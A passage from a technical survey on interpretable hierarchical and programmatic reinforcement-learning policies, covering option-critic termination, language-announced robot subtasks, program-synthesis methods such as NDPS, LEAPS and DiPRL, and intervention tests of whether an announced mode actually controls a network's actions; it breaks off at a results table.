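The return also doesn't penalise the opposite failure, in which one option contains the whole optimal policy and runs for the entire episode while the others go unused. An operator would see a rapidly changing option number in the first case and a constant one in the second, and could learn little from either.

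### Charging for switches

Harb, Bacon and colleagues proposed a remedy in *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017). They charge the agent a deliberation cost $\eta$ whenever it switches, and subtract the cost from the reward. The termination update then uses

$$Q_\Omega(s',\omega) - V_\Omega(s') + \eta.$$

If $\eta = 0.5$ and a new choice is worth 10, an option worth 9.8 keeps running, but one worth 9.4 becomes more likely to end. This is hysteresis with a band measured in expected reward instead of metres.

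The agent may therefore keep an option that is slightly worse than another. The designer also has to tune the cost. If it is too low, the options still last one step, and if it is too high, the first option never ends. If the designer doubles all the rewards, the cost must also be doubled to keep the same behaviour.

*Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) replaces the fixed cost with one that the agent learns for each combination of state and option. The designer doesn't have to choose the cost, but an operator can no longer rely on the same margin everywhere.

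### Learning where options may start

The original option-critic lets every option start in every state, so no option is reserved for a particular part of the task. Khetarpal and colleagues replace each option's set of starting states with an interest function, which the agent learns by gradient updates along with everything else. They wanted options that people could interpret and an agent could reuse.

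According to *Attention Option-Critic* (2022), the interest functions are initially biased towards making every option available everywhere, so whether the options specialise depends on training. Another approach works backwards from the goal and makes each option end where the next can start. This produces a clear sequence, but the options depend heavily on the task, so the agent has to relearn them for each new task.

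An interest function is also harder to check than a written starting condition. A rule such as "start only if the gripper is empty" applies in every state, while a learned function may assign a small nonzero interest to an option in a state where it makes no sense.

### Why more options helped in FourRooms

Some of the evidence for option-critic came from FourRooms, a small grid of four rooms connected by doorways. Agents with more options reached the goal faster. But adding options also adds parameters and gives the selector more to choose from, so the improvement may not come from acting in longer stretches.

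Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, separated these effects. They used five versions of a grid with 104 free cells and the goal in the east doorway. Moves always worked in one version, and the other four had random slips or jumps. They trained agents with one, two, four and eight options for 1,000 episodes, and ran each configuration 350 times with different random seeds.

They then froze the trained agents and calculated the expected number of steps to the goal, with a limit of 1,000. They switched off any extra random actions inside the options but let the selector keep making 10% of its choices at random. Because they calculated the result exactly, the only uncertainty comes from differences between training runs.

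The gain remained when every option lasted only one step, so it did not depend on long-running options. In a version of the task that subtracts 1 from the reward for every step, agents with learned termination improved from 962 steps with one option to 117 with eight. Agents that had to choose again at every step improved from 963 to 122. The difference between the two kinds of agent was within random variation for every number of options.

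Late in training with the original reward (1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise), the learned rule reduced the number of steps by 12–24% with two options, made little difference with four, and increased the number by 11–37% with eight.

Liu and Jing's proof includes an example in which the rule does harm. Option G gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, while option B always gives 1/2. The agent tries each option twice, and with probability 1/16 both tries of G give 0. The selector adds a bonus for options with few tries, so it later proposes G again. But the termination rule compares only the averages, 0 for G and 1/2 for B, and keeps B running. The agent never collects the data that would correct its mistake, and from then on it receives an average of 1/4 less reward per step than it would with G.

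This is a worst case. If the running option is the best, the same rule keeps the agent from wasting steps on a bad alternative.

Extra options helped because of a fault in how each option learned. Option-critic's original settings multiply an action's advantage by 250 before it affects the action's probability. With four equally likely actions, an advantage of 0.008 raises the chosen action's probability from 25% to 71%, and an advantage of 0.032 raises it to about 99.9%. The option then almost never takes any other action in that state, even if its first estimate was wrong.

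Liu and Jing call this "policy necrosis". With the cost of 1 per step, they count an option as stuck in a cell if its preferred action doesn't bring the agent closer to the goal. In one version with random jumps, a typical option was stuck in about 59% of cells, whether the agent had one option or eight. The chance that all of them were stuck in the same cell fell sharply:

| Options | Cells where every option is stuck | Cells where the selector picks a stuck option although another would work | Expected steps |
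|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 0% | 959.5 |
| 2 | 36.5% | 17.6% | 875.8 |
| 4 | 15.5% | 32.9% | 509.4 |
| 8 | 3.9% | 42.7% | 220.5 |

The extra options were backups. If they had failed independently, all eight would have been stuck in $0.594^8 = 1.5\%$ of cells. They failed together somewhat more often than that.

With eight options, the selector's preferred option worked in only about 53% of cells, compared with 41% for the single option. Performance improved by much more than this, probably in part because the selector's random choices can free an agent from a cell as long as at least one option works there.

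**Restoring exploration.** If the fault lies inside each option, repairing it should make the backups unnecessary. With the original reward, Liu and Jing trained agents for 500 episodes, copied them, and made one copy take 10% of its actions at random for the remaining 500. In a separate test with the cost per step, agents took random actions throughout training. The table gives the expected number of steps, averaged over the five versions of the grid:

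| Options | Goal reward, no random actions | Goal reward, random actions | Step cost, no random actions | Step cost, random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306.7 | 55.4 | 963.2 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 152.9 | 67.2 | 822.3 | 45.2 |
| 4 | 79.1 | 69.3 | 384.4 | 55.1 |
| 8 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 122.5 | 85.0 |

With the original reward, exploration reduced the single-option agent's expected steps from 306.7 to 55.4, and all 350 runs improved. This agent did about as well as one with eight options and no exploration. With a penalty per step, agents that explored got worse with every increase in the number of options, because they divided the same amount of experience among more policies. This reward favours a single option that runs for the whole episode.

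### What an option number means

Suppose option 2 is stuck on "left" in a cell where the agent should go right, and option 5 doesn't have this fault. When the agent enters the cell, the selector switches to option 5 only to avoid the fault, and the display changes from 2 to 5. An observer might mistake this for a new stage of the task or a change of plan. Training again with another seed would put the faults in different cells and give both numbers different meanings.

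A learned option number therefore need not correspond to a regime such as "cruising" or "following", even when it improves performance and determines which policy runs. This is an inference from the results, because Liu and Jing measured performance and did not ask people to interpret the numbers.

The study is a preprint, and its most detailed results come from a small grid where a program can list the best actions in every cell. The researchers also trained neural networks on two continuous versions of the same floor plan, with 50 runs each. Random actions again helped a single option greatly, reducing its average from 977 steps to 299 in one version. The effect of learned termination was inconclusive. With eight options, it reduced steps by 29% in one version and increased them by 16% in the other, and both results were compatible with no effect.

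The paper's description of the random jumps also can't be quite right. If half of all moves sent the agent to a random cell, as the paper states for one version, the agent would land on the goal by chance about once every 208 steps, and the averages of 500 to 960 steps in the first table would be impossible. Comparisons between agents on the same grid may still hold, but the step counts are less certain.

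Choosing again at every step did make performance worse in a different kind of hierarchy. *Select-to-Act* (Zhang, Koziak and Guo, 2026) trained an agent for a grid game that comes with written instructions. A selector picks one sentence from the instructions, and a low-level policy follows it for ten steps. Win rates were similar when the selector chose every 5 to 20 steps, but noticeably lower and more variable when it chose at every step. The comparison covers only three runs per setting, but it suggests that Liu and Jing's result for option-critic may not apply to every hierarchical policy.

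The sentences also give each choice a meaning before training starts. The game provides new instructions for each episode, but the agent never has more than 64 sentences to choose from, so they form a finite set of modes. The agent won 60% of games with two monsters and simple language, compared with 50% for the best earlier method. In the hardest setting, it won 29%, compared with 24%.

### Robots that write their next subtask

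Many current robot systems announce what they are doing in words. A high-level vision-language model writes a subtask based on the scene, such as "reach for the carrot". A low-level vision-language-action model then takes that text and images as input and produces the movements to carry out the subtask.

Hi Robot, π0.5 and Gemini Robotics 1.5 are well-known examples from 2025. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes Hi Robot as two separate models and groups π0.5 with systems that write intermediate reasoning and produce actions in one trained policy. *τ0-VLA* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists all three among systems that connect slower reasoning about a task to faster motor control.

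The table compares the two 2026 robot systems with the game-playing agent from *Select-to-Act*:

| | τ0-VLA | Steerable Policies | *Select-to-Act* |
|---|---|---|---|
| High level chooses | about once a second | every 5 or 20 steps | every 10 steps |
| Low level acts | about 30 times a second | every step | every step |
| Low-level inputs | camera views, the robot's own position, the subtask, robot type and settings | one camera image and the command | game state, task description and the chosen sentence |
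| Low-level training | imitation of 40,115 hours of robot data, then of demonstrations for each task | imitation of robot data with nearly 2 million generated commands | reinforcement learning |

(The inputs for Steerable Policies are those of the main version, built on an open model called OpenVLA.)

A low-level policy that receives the overall task as well as the announcement could select actions without using the announcement. In both robot systems, the low-level policy receives the current subtask or command but not the overall task. The image alone can still suggest an action, so a separate test is needed to check whether the robot's movements follow the announcement.

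In τ0-VLA, the high-level model takes much longer to write a subtask than the low-level policy takes to run one step of motor control, so the two run in parallel. The low-level policy follows the latest subtask until a new one arrives, even if the high-level model is slow or fails. This keeps the movements smooth, but it is the same default that kept the invented car cruising after its distance sensor failed. A time limit on each subtask, followed by a safe stop, would provide a fallback.

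Cai and colleagues tested the system ten times on each of four household tasks, which took 3 to 10 minutes. The low-level policy succeeded in 11 of 40 attempts when it received the whole instruction, and in 18 of 40 when it received one subtask at a time. This difference could be due to chance.

The clearest gain was in cooking tomatoes and eggs, where successes rose from 0 to 4 out of 10. Salt is hard to see once it is in the pan, so a policy that relied on the current image tended to add it twice or leave it out. The high-level model keeps a written record of completed steps, which solved this problem. The success rate for making milk tea did not change, because most failures came from putting on the lid or inserting the straw.

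(π0.5 succeeded in 9 of the 40 attempts. It also received the whole instruction at once, so this result doesn't measure how well it works with announced subtasks.)

A robot can also carry out the wrong subtask perfectly. In one test, a robot had to sort four books by height by swapping two at a time. When the starting order was missing from the training data, the high-level model chose the right swap only 50% of the time. Adding a search step that runs when the model is uncertain raised accuracy to 74%. This step generates an image of each candidate subtask's result, scores the images, and then writes the final choice.

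Another problem is that a short subtask may be too vague to correct a mistake. In one case described by Chen and colleagues, the robot kept reaching for a mushroom instead of a hammer. The high-level model detected the error, but a system limited to subtasks could only repeat "reach for the hammer". They therefore trained the low-level policy to also accept movements such as "move right and up", as well as points and paths in the camera image.

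When a person could give any of these commands, at most once every two seconds, the robot completed nearly all the test tasks. No single type of command was best for every task. An off-the-shelf vision-language model also did better with the full range of commands than with subtasks alone.

### Turning sentences into modes

Options described in free language do not form a finite set of modes. "Pick up the cup" and "grasp the mug" may mean the same thing, so the display can change while the robot's behaviour stays the same. The low-level network may also respond differently to the two wordings. When Cai and colleagues measured accuracy, comparing the exact words would have rejected correct answers, so they used a language model to check whether two sentences described the same step, with the same arm, action, object, destination and state.

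More expressive commands make the problem worse. If a camera image has 200 by 200 pixels, "grasp at [x, y]" already has 40,000 versions.

A fixed vocabulary would solve this. A designer could list the allowed arms, actions, objects and destinations, and have the high-level model choose one entry from each list instead of writing freely. With 2 arms, 6 actions, 10 objects and 5 destinations, there are at most 600 combinations, many of which make no sense and can be removed. A single task could need far fewer. Cai and colleagues divide making milk tea into 13 steps, so 13 modes and a fallback for "none of these" might be enough for that task.

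Including coordinates does not have to increase the number of modes. "Grasp" can be a single mode with a target position, just as an autopilot's climb mode has a target rate. The display would show the mode and mark the target on the camera image. This design keeps much of the precision of Chen and colleagues' commands, but the robot would lose any correction that the vocabulary leaves out.

A finite list also lets a designer write guards around the high-level model's choices. In the cooking task, for example, a guard could block "add salt" once the record shows that the robot has added it. The guard would work whatever the model proposed, provided the record was right.

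## Learning a policy that is itself a program or a state machine

The robots that output their next subtask still rely on a neural network for every movement. A programmatic policy usually contains no network after training, because the algorithm can only return code in the small language the designer chose.

### A language for a racing car

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, used this approach to drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS. The controller reads 29 sensors and sets the acceleration and steering. The researchers assumed that a good driver could switch between several proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers, without knowing the settings of each one or when to switch. They wrote this assumption down as a sketch, a grammar with blanks for the unknown parts:

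$$
\begin{aligned}
E &::= C \;\mid\; \text{if } B \text{ then } E_1 \text{ else } E_2 \\
C &::= c_1 P + c_2 I + c_3 D \\
B &::= c_0 + c_1 x_1 + \dots + c_k x_k > 0 \;\mid\; B_1 \text{ and } B_2 \;\mid\; B_1 \text{ or } B_2
\end{aligned}
$$

A program $E$ is either a single PID controller $C$ or a condition $B$ with a program for each outcome. The $x$ values are the latest sensor readings, and the algorithm has to find the numbers $c$.

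A PID controller is a standard way to hold a quantity at a target. The proportional term $P$ is the current error, the target minus the latest reading. The integral term $I$ sums recent errors (here the last five), which corrects small, persistent errors. The derivative term $D$ measures how fast the reading is changing and weakens the correction as the reading approaches the target.

Programs in this language have branches but no modes, so a designer who wants modes has to add them to the language.

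The racing program described earlier, with its two target engine speeds, is one that the algorithm found for the acceleration. If $r$ is the latest engine speed, $r'$ the one before it and $x$ the car's position across the track, then

$$a = 3.97\,(g - r) + 0.01 \sum_{\text{last five}} (g - r_i) + 48.79\,(r' - r), \qquad g = \begin{cases} 0.44 & \text{if } |x| < 0.001, \\ 0.40 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

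Suppose the engine speed has been steady at 0.40. On the centre line, the proportional term is $3.97 \times 0.04 = 0.159$ and the integral term adds 0.002, so the car accelerates gently. Off the centre line, all three terms are zero. If the speed has instead just risen from 0.39 to 0.40, the derivative term is −0.488, which outweighs the others, and the car eases off.

The program uses only two of the 29 sensors. Both branches have the same three multipliers, so the program is effectively one PID controller with two targets, like an autopilot's climb mode with two climb rates. The switch between them may not matter much on easier tracks. When Verma and colleagues removed branching from the grammar, the resulting program was only 0.04 seconds per lap slower on the easier of their two tracks, but about six seconds slower on the harder one.

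### Imitating a neural driver

Searching for a program by reward alone is difficult because a small change to a condition can turn a good lap into a crash. Verma and colleagues' algorithm, neurally directed program search (NDPS), gets around this by first training a neural network to drive. It then looks for a program that acts like the network:

1. The network drives a lap, and the algorithm records the sensor readings and the network's actions.
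2. The algorithm builds a pool of programs that imitate the network, runs each one in the simulator, and keeps the one with the highest reward.
3. The current program drives a lap. The algorithm adds the readings from this lap to its records, along with the action the network would have taken for each.
4. The algorithm lists programs with a similar structure, shorter ones first, and tunes their numbers. It chooses the program $e$ with the smallest total difference from the network $e_N$, which is $\sum_h \lVert e(h) - e_N(h) \rVert$ over the recorded histories $h$.
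5. If the new program earns more reward, the algorithm returns to step 3. Otherwise it stops.

The third step adapts an older imitation method called DAgger. A program that steers slightly differently from the network soon reaches positions the network never visits, which the original records don't cover. Without this step, the search failed to find, within twelve hours, a program that could finish a lap on either track. It also failed without the sketch. Without a neural teacher, it found a slow program for the easier track and none for the harder one.

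VIPER, the decision-tree method described earlier, uses the same idea but gives more weight to the states where a mistake is costly. If the teacher's estimate of the return from action $a$ in state $s$ is $Q(s,a)$, the weight of the state is

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

A state whose actions are worth 10 and 9.9 has a weight of 0.1, the difference between the two values, while a state whose actions are worth 10 and 2 has a weight of 8. This weighting makes training use a small tree's few branches for decisions where the choice of action matters.

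In both methods, the teacher learns without regard to what a program can express, so a network can get its reward through quick corrections that no short program could copy. The racing network steered much more abruptly than the program that imitated it. On the easier track, the standard deviation of its steering actions was 0.60, versus 0.13 for the program.

*Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced PROPEL, which keeps the teacher closer to the program. In each round, the teacher is the current program plus a neural correction to its output. Gradient training improves the teacher, and a program search then finds a new program that imitates it. The next round starts from this new program, so the teacher stays close to something the language can express. This is a form of mirror descent, which takes a step in a large space of policies and then projects the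 result back onto the smaller space of programs.

### Searching a space of programs

LEAPS, from the 2021 paper *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, generates programs for Karel, the grid world mentioned earlier, without needing a neural policy to imitate. The programs are written in a language with actions such as "move" and "turn left", tests such as "the front is clear", and loops.

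Loops give a program memory, because the line being executed works like an unnamed mode. For example, a short program might move while there is no marker, pick up the marker it finds, and then turn left. After picking up the marker, the agent again sees no marker, but this time it turns instead of moving.

LEAPS first trains an encoder, which turns a program into a list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns the numbers back into a program. Training arranges the lists so that similar ones produce programs with similar behaviour. The search then proceeds as follows:

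1. Choose a random list of numbers as the centre.
2. Add random noise to it many times to produce a population of lists.
3. Decode each list into a program, run the program, and record its return.
4. Average the best lists to get a new centre, and repeat from step 2 until the return stops improving.

This method avoids editing the code directly, where changing one word can ruin a program. But Lin and colleagues point out that it and a successor were limited to programs of fewer than 120 symbols and tasks of fewer than 400 steps.

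These four methods are now mostly history. Later researchers reuse parts of them or compare new methods with them.

### A teacher that adapts to a state machine

Inala and colleagues wanted a policy with explicit modes, so they trained a state machine. State machines are hard to train because they mix discrete choices, such as which modes connect, with continuous ones, such as speeds and thresholds. Their method, adaptive teaching, alternates between a teacher that has no state machine and a student that is a state machine.

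For each of several starting positions, the teacher computes a loop-free plan, which is a fixed sequence of actions with a duration for each. A plan for the parking car might start with going forward and left for one second, then backward and right for one second. Such a plan is fairly easy to optimise because it has no guards, but it works only from the position it was made for.

**Grouping actions into modes.** The student has to cover all the plans with a few modes. Suppose two plans contain these segments, each given as velocity and steering angle:

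| Plan | Forward and left | Back and right | Forward and right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider space | 2.5, 0.36 | −2.1, −0.10 | 1.6, −0.34 |
| Tighter space | 2.3, 0.34 | −1.9, −0.08 | 1.6, −0.36 |

Averaging each column gives the velocities and angles of the three modes in the parking machine. The segments are invented for illustration. In practice, the algorithm also has to work out which segments belong together.

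**Searching for guards.** The plans show when each mode change should happen. Suppose the forward segments end when the gap in front is 0.29 in one plan and 0.31 in the other, and all earlier readings in those segments are at least 0.35. A guard of "0.31 or less" then holds at the end of both segments and at no earlier point in either. If no single comparison works, the search can join several with "and" or "or".

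Sometimes no simple guard fits all the teacher's plans. If the car turns back at a gap of 0.60 in one plan and 0.31 in another, no single threshold on the gap can reproduce both. An ordinary teacher would leave the student with a poor compromise. The adaptive teacher makes new plans that must both get the car out and stay close to what the current machine does. Over several rounds, the gaps at which the car turns back become similar across plans, and a simple guard becomes possible.

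Adding modes makes the search much harder. Each of the $n(n-1)$ possible transitions between $n$ modes may be present or absent, so the number of possible structures is

$$2^{n(n-1)}.$$

There are 64 possible transition structures for three modes, 4,096 for four, and about $10^{27}$ for ten. The plans rule out many of them, because a mode change that never happens in any plan needs no guard. But adding modes also adds ways to group the segments, and a wrong grouping produces examples that no sensible guard can fit.

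### Programs as modes

The modes in Lin and colleagues' Program Machine Policies (2023) are whole Karel programs. The method finds them one at a time, using the encoder and decoder from LEAPS. It scores each candidate by running it in random sequences with the programs already chosen and averaging the rewards. It then multiplies the average by a factor that falls as the candidate becomes more similar to an existing mode. The factor is 0.27 if the candidate's vector points in the same direction as an existing mode's, and 0.5 if the two are at right angles. A near-copy therefore needs almost twice the average reward of a candidate at right angles to be chosen over it.

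The tasks used three or five modes. The neural network that switches between them is essential. When Lin and colleagues kept the programs but switched between them at random, the average score on a task of climbing up and down stairs fell from 0.76 to 0.02.

A state machine was extracted from the network using Koul and colleagues' method to make the switching readable, but the network still makes the decisions.

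A mode also runs until its program ends or has taken 200 actions, and the network can't switch modes in between. A robot controlled this way would react too slowly to a hazard that appears while a program is running. A designer would need a separate written guard that can interrupt any program and start a fallback mode.

### Softening a program and hardening it again

All these searches test many programs and get little information from most of them. Gradient training uses experience more efficiently, but it requires a policy whose output changes smoothly with its parameters, and an "if" statement switches abruptly between branches.

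The usual solution is to soften the program during training. If the condition is $\phi(s) > 0$, the softened version gives the first branch a weight of

$$\sigma(\phi(s)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\phi(s)}}$$

and the other branch the rest. At $\phi = 0.5$ the weights are 62% and 38%, and at $\phi = 4$ they are 98% and 2%. The structure can be soft as well. Instead of committing to one program, the policy is a mixture of programs of different depths, with a trainable probability for each.

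At the end, somebody has to turn this mixture into a single program. A 2022 method by Wenjie Qiu and He Zhu, called π-PRL, keeps the most probable program, makes its conditions strict, and trains its numbers further. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, show that this can destroy much of what the policy has learned. If $m$ is the total probability of the discarded programs, the change in expected return is

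$$J_{\text{discrete}} - J_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[\, m\,(Q_{\text{keep}}(s) - Q_{\text{discard}}(s)) \,\big],$$

where the two $Q$ terms are the average values of following the programs that are kept and discarded. The loss is large when the mixture relied heavily on programs that are no longer there.

DiPRL makes $m$, the probability discarded in the conversion, small beforehand. During training, it penalizes the entropy $H$ of the mixture, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. Since $m \le 1 - e^{-H}$, a low entropy keeps $m$ small. The penalty starts weak, so that training can explore different structures, and grows if the entropy stays above a target.

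The table compares average rewards over three training runs. In DoorKey, an agent finds a key, unlocks a door and reaches a goal. The other tasks involve simulated robots.

| Task | π-PRL, softened | π-PRL, made discrete | π-PRL, after further training | DiPRL, discrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Jumping hurdles | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 |
| Pushing an object | −82 | −103 | −80 | −79 |
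| Four-legged robot in a maze | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 |

DiPRL produced the best discrete program on all four tasks. In the maze, however, it scored lower than the softened policy, so using a discrete program may still have reduced performance. Three runs are too few for precise comparisons. On the hurdles, for example, the standard deviation of π-PRL's final reward was 916.

The formula doesn't explain every collapse. On the hurdles, π-PRL's mixture was almost a single program before the conversion, with entropy at 0.4% of the maximum, but the reward still fell by about 1,100. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the conditions becoming strict, a change the formula leaves out. The reward of the final discrete program therefore needs to be measured even when the entropy is close to zero.

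The strength of the penalty matters too. DiPRL's DoorKey score fell from 0.62 to 0.13 on conversion when the penalty weight was fixed at 0.01, but stayed at 0.95 when the weight was adjusted automatically.

DiPRL's language has only "if" and "else", with no loops or stored mode, so its programs are not state machines. Hu and colleagues want to add loops and similar structures later.

### How deep a program should be

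Hu, Zhang and Baier also built ProRL, a system for scheduling factory jobs (*Scheduling That Speaks*, 2026). Each job needs several machines in a fixed order, and the goal is to finish the last job as early as possible. At each step, ProRL's program chooses one of five standard rules of thumb, such as working on the job with the shortest next operation, rather than scheduling operations directly.

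ProRL changes the structure of a program at random, tunes the numbers of each variant, and keeps the best. One of the programs it found is:

- If $1.00 + 0.79\,LD - 0.84\,AM + 1.20\,AO - 0.84\,JD - 1.84\,ST > 0$, choose the job with the most work remaining.
- Otherwise, if $-1.11 - 0.24\,LD + 1.66\,AM + 1.35\,AO - 1.98\,JD + 1.46\,ST > 0$, choose the job with the fewest operations remaining.
- Otherwise, choose the job with the shortest next operation.

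$AM$ and $AO$ are the shares of machines and operations that are available. The others measure how unevenly work is spread across machines ($LD$), jobs ($JD$) and single operations ($ST$).

On the largest problems, with 100 jobs and 20 machines, ProRL's schedules were about 1% longer than the best known ones, compared with 8% for the best single rule. On problems with 15 jobs and 15 machines, the figures were 9% and 19%. However, the researchers trained a new program for each problem, using up to 10,000 trial schedules. The results therefore show how well a program can fit one problem, but give less evidence about whether it would work on a different set of jobs.

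Hu and colleagues prove that a deeper program can come closer to the best possible policy. If every condition shrinks the diameter of the region it divides to at most a fraction $c$ of its previous value, the loss from using a program of depth $d$ is at most a constant times $c^d$. This bound falls slowly with depth. The five inputs each range from 0 to 1, so they form a five-dimensional cube with a diameter of 2.24. Halving the cube along four different sides reduces its diameter only to 1.41, so after four levels of conditions the bound would still be 63% of its original value.

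Hu and colleagues limited programs to a depth of 4, following earlier work, because people find large programs hard to understand. They did not compare depths, so their results can't show what a fifth level would add.

The DiPRL experiments offer some indirect evidence that depth may help, but that the way an algorithm finds the numbers in a program can matter more. With a maximum depth of 6, DiPRL's final programs had average depths between 1.7 and 4.7. On a task where a weak car has to climb a hill, they were deeper than π-PRL's (3.7 compared with 1.3) and did better. On the hurdles, the two algorithms' programs had the same average depth, but their rewards differed by more than 1,100.

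### What a reader can do with the program

Suppose a factory manager asks why the scheduler chose the job with the fewest operations remaining. The inputs were $LD = 0.5$, $AM = 0.5$, $AO = 0.3$, $JD = 0.4$ and $ST = 0.8$. The first condition comes to −0.47 and fails, and the second comes to 0.38 and holds. The manager can also work out that, with the other inputs the same, any $ST$ below 0.54 would have made the program choose the job with the most work remaining.

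The manager could edit a guard by lowering the constant 1.00 in the first condition, so that the program chooses the job with the most work remaining less often. The manager can easily see which decisions will change, but the effect on the finishing time is harder to predict. The algorithm tuned all the numbers together, so the manager needs to test the edited program again.

**Prove a bound.** Verma and colleagues proved that if the engine speed changes very little over the last six readings (by less than 0.006 in total), the racing program's acceleration changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. The result can be checked by hand:

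| Source of the change | Largest contribution |
|---|---|
| Derivative term | $48.79 \times 0.006 = 0.293$ |
| Proportional term | $3.97 \times 0.006 = 0.024$ |
| Switch between targets | $(3.97 + 5 \times 0.01) \times 0.04 = 0.161$ |
| Total | 0.478 |

The integral term adds less than 0.001 beyond what it contributes to the switch. So about a third of the possible jump comes from switching between branches, and an engineer could reduce that part by moving the two targets closer together.

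Verma and colleagues also proved that the acceleration always stays between −54.53 and 53.03, but this isn't useful because the simulator already restricts it to a much narrower range. For ProRL, Hu and colleagues present a plot of 20,000 sampled decisions as an example of policy verification. The plot shows that similar situations mostly lead to the same rule, but it isn't a proof, because there could be exceptions between the samples.

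### Large programs and neural inputs

Each of these uses becomes harder as the program grows. A fully branched program with four levels of ProRL's conditions would have 15 conditions and 90 numbers. As with a deep VIPER tree, a person could trace one decision but not easily grasp the whole. Programs also become harder to read as the number of inputs grows. DiPRL balances a pole on a cart with a single, easy-to-follow condition on four quantities. For a walking robot, a program of the same depth would have dozens of numbers in that one condition. Hu and colleagues did not test whether people understand the programs better than networks, and leave this for future work.

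The other obstacle is perception. The racing simulator reports the car's exact position, and Karel's language includes a reliable test for whether the way ahead is clear. Verma and colleagues note that they used only such symbolic inputs. A real car would probably need a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. The racing program treats the car as centred when the reading is within 0.001 of zero, so an error of 0.01 in the estimate could easily make it select the wrong target.

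Only some of the proofs would still hold. The limit on changes in acceleration holds even if the position reading is wrong, because it already allows for a switch between targets. But a proof that the car stays on the track would also need a limit on the network's error. The program would be as readable as before, but reading it might not explain a bad decision, because the cause could be in the network, which nobody can read.

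## Testing whether the announced mode controls the behaviour

In a state machine, the mode determines which code runs, but a network that announces a mode may produce the same action whatever it announces. The two controllers can look alike in normal use, so a designer has to test whether the announced mode affects the action. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for the degree to which an announcement determines the action.

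### Modes that select and modes that accompany

If an engineer changes the stored mode of the parking machine from $m_1$ to $m_2$, the car reverses, because the program looks up the velocity for $m_2$. Changing the stored previous advisory in ACAS Xu makes the code run a different network. Because nothing can bypass the mode in either system, the engineer only has to check that the display reads the same variable as the code that selects the controller, and that each in-mode controller behaves as its name suggests.

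When a single network receives both the mode and the full observation, the mode is no longer guaranteed to control the behaviour. Among the reward-machine methods, this affects CRM but not QRM, because CRM uses a shared network and training may leave the machine state with little influence on its output. Robots that write their next subtask have the same weakness.

When the network produces both the announcement and the action, the observation influences both. They can therefore agree without one affecting the other.

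### The intervention test

The way to find out is to overwrite the mode, hold the observation fixed, and see whether the action changes as the new mode implies. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, state the condition formally for a driving network that writes its reasoning in stages $z_1, \dots, z_K$ before it produces an action $a$. In the formula below, $do(z_k = z')$ means that somebody overwrites stage $k$ with a new text $z'$. A faithful policy must satisfy

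$$p\big(a \mid o, z_1, \dots, z_{k-1}, do(z_k = z')\big) = \sum_{z_{k+1}, \dots, z_K} p(z_{k+1}, \dots, z_K \mid z')\; p(a \mid z_K).$$

The left side is the distribution of actions after the overwrite, given the observation $o$ and the earlier stages. On the right side, the later stages depend only on the new text, and the action depends only on the last stage. If somebody overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car must turn right, and the camera image must not be able to restore the original plan by another route.

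For a controller that announces a single mode $m$, this reduces to

$$p(a \mid do(m = m'), o) = p(a \mid m').$$

This is too strict for most controllers with modes, since $o$ is missing from the right-hand side. Taken literally, a car in "turn right" could not look at the road while turning. A more practical requirement is that the action belongs to $A_{m'}(o)$, the set of actions that fit mode $m'$ in that situation. Two numbers then describe the controller:

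$$\text{agreement} = P\big(a \in A_m(o)\big), \qquad \text{obedience} = P\big(a \in A_{m'}(o) \mid do(m = m')\big).$$

Agreement uses the mode that the network announced itself, and obedience uses a different mode that the tester inserted.

The test needs two controls. The first is to reinsert the network's own announcement, which should leave the action unchanged. If the action changes, the insertion itself disturbs the network. The second, for modes that are sentences, is to insert a paraphrase, because new wording may change the action even when the meaning is the same. The inserted mode also has to be possible in the scene. If there is a wall on the right, a car's failure to follow an inserted "turn right" is not useful evidence that the mode doesn't control its behaviour.

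### An invented example

Suppose a delivery robot meets obstacles in a corridor and announces "pass left" or "pass right" before steering. In 1,000 recorded encounters with room on both sides, it steers the way it announced 950 times, so agreement is 95%. An engineer then replays the same 1,000 observations with the announcement reversed. The robot follows the reversed announcement only 400 times, so obedience is 40%.

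A network that ignored the announcement would still score 5%, because reversing the announcement would make it match the steering in the 50 encounters where the robot originally steered against it. At least 350 of the 400 cases where the steering matched the reversed announcement must therefore be real changes of direction. The announcement has some influence, but in most encounters the camera image overrides it.

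An operator who watched this robot for a week would probably trust the display. But if the operator corrected "pass left" to "pass right" because of a wet floor that the camera couldn't see, the announced mode would conflict with the image, and the robot would follow the correction only about 40% of the time.

### Modes with different names and the same behaviour

Low obedience can also mean that two modes do the same thing. To check this, an engineer can run every pair of modes on the same observations and average the difference between their actions:

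$$D(m, m') = \mathbb{E}_o\big[\,d\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o, m),\, \pi(\cdot \mid o, m')\big)\,\big],$$

where $d$ measures how far apart two action distributions are. If $D$ is close to zero, the display is probably offering the operator a distinction that makes no difference. The check is worth running on selected modes too, because two separately trained networks can learn the same behaviour.

An average can hide a rare but important difference. Two ACAS Xu networks might agree in every distant encounter and differ only in the last few seconds before a collision, so the engineer should also look at the largest differences. Two modes may also choose identical actions but have different guards, so modes are safe to merge only if they have the same actions and equivalent exits. For example, a robot that walks the same way before and after checking a door still needs both modes if it has to remember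 the check.

### What happens when researchers edit a car's reasoning

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran the intervention test on four driving models. They edited each model's reasoning, kept the scene fixed, and measured the average distance between the old and new trajectories, subtracting the change a paraphrase caused. For comparison, they also measured how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the cameras.

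The table shows two of the models. DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV are sets of recorded driving scenes, and the distances are in metres.

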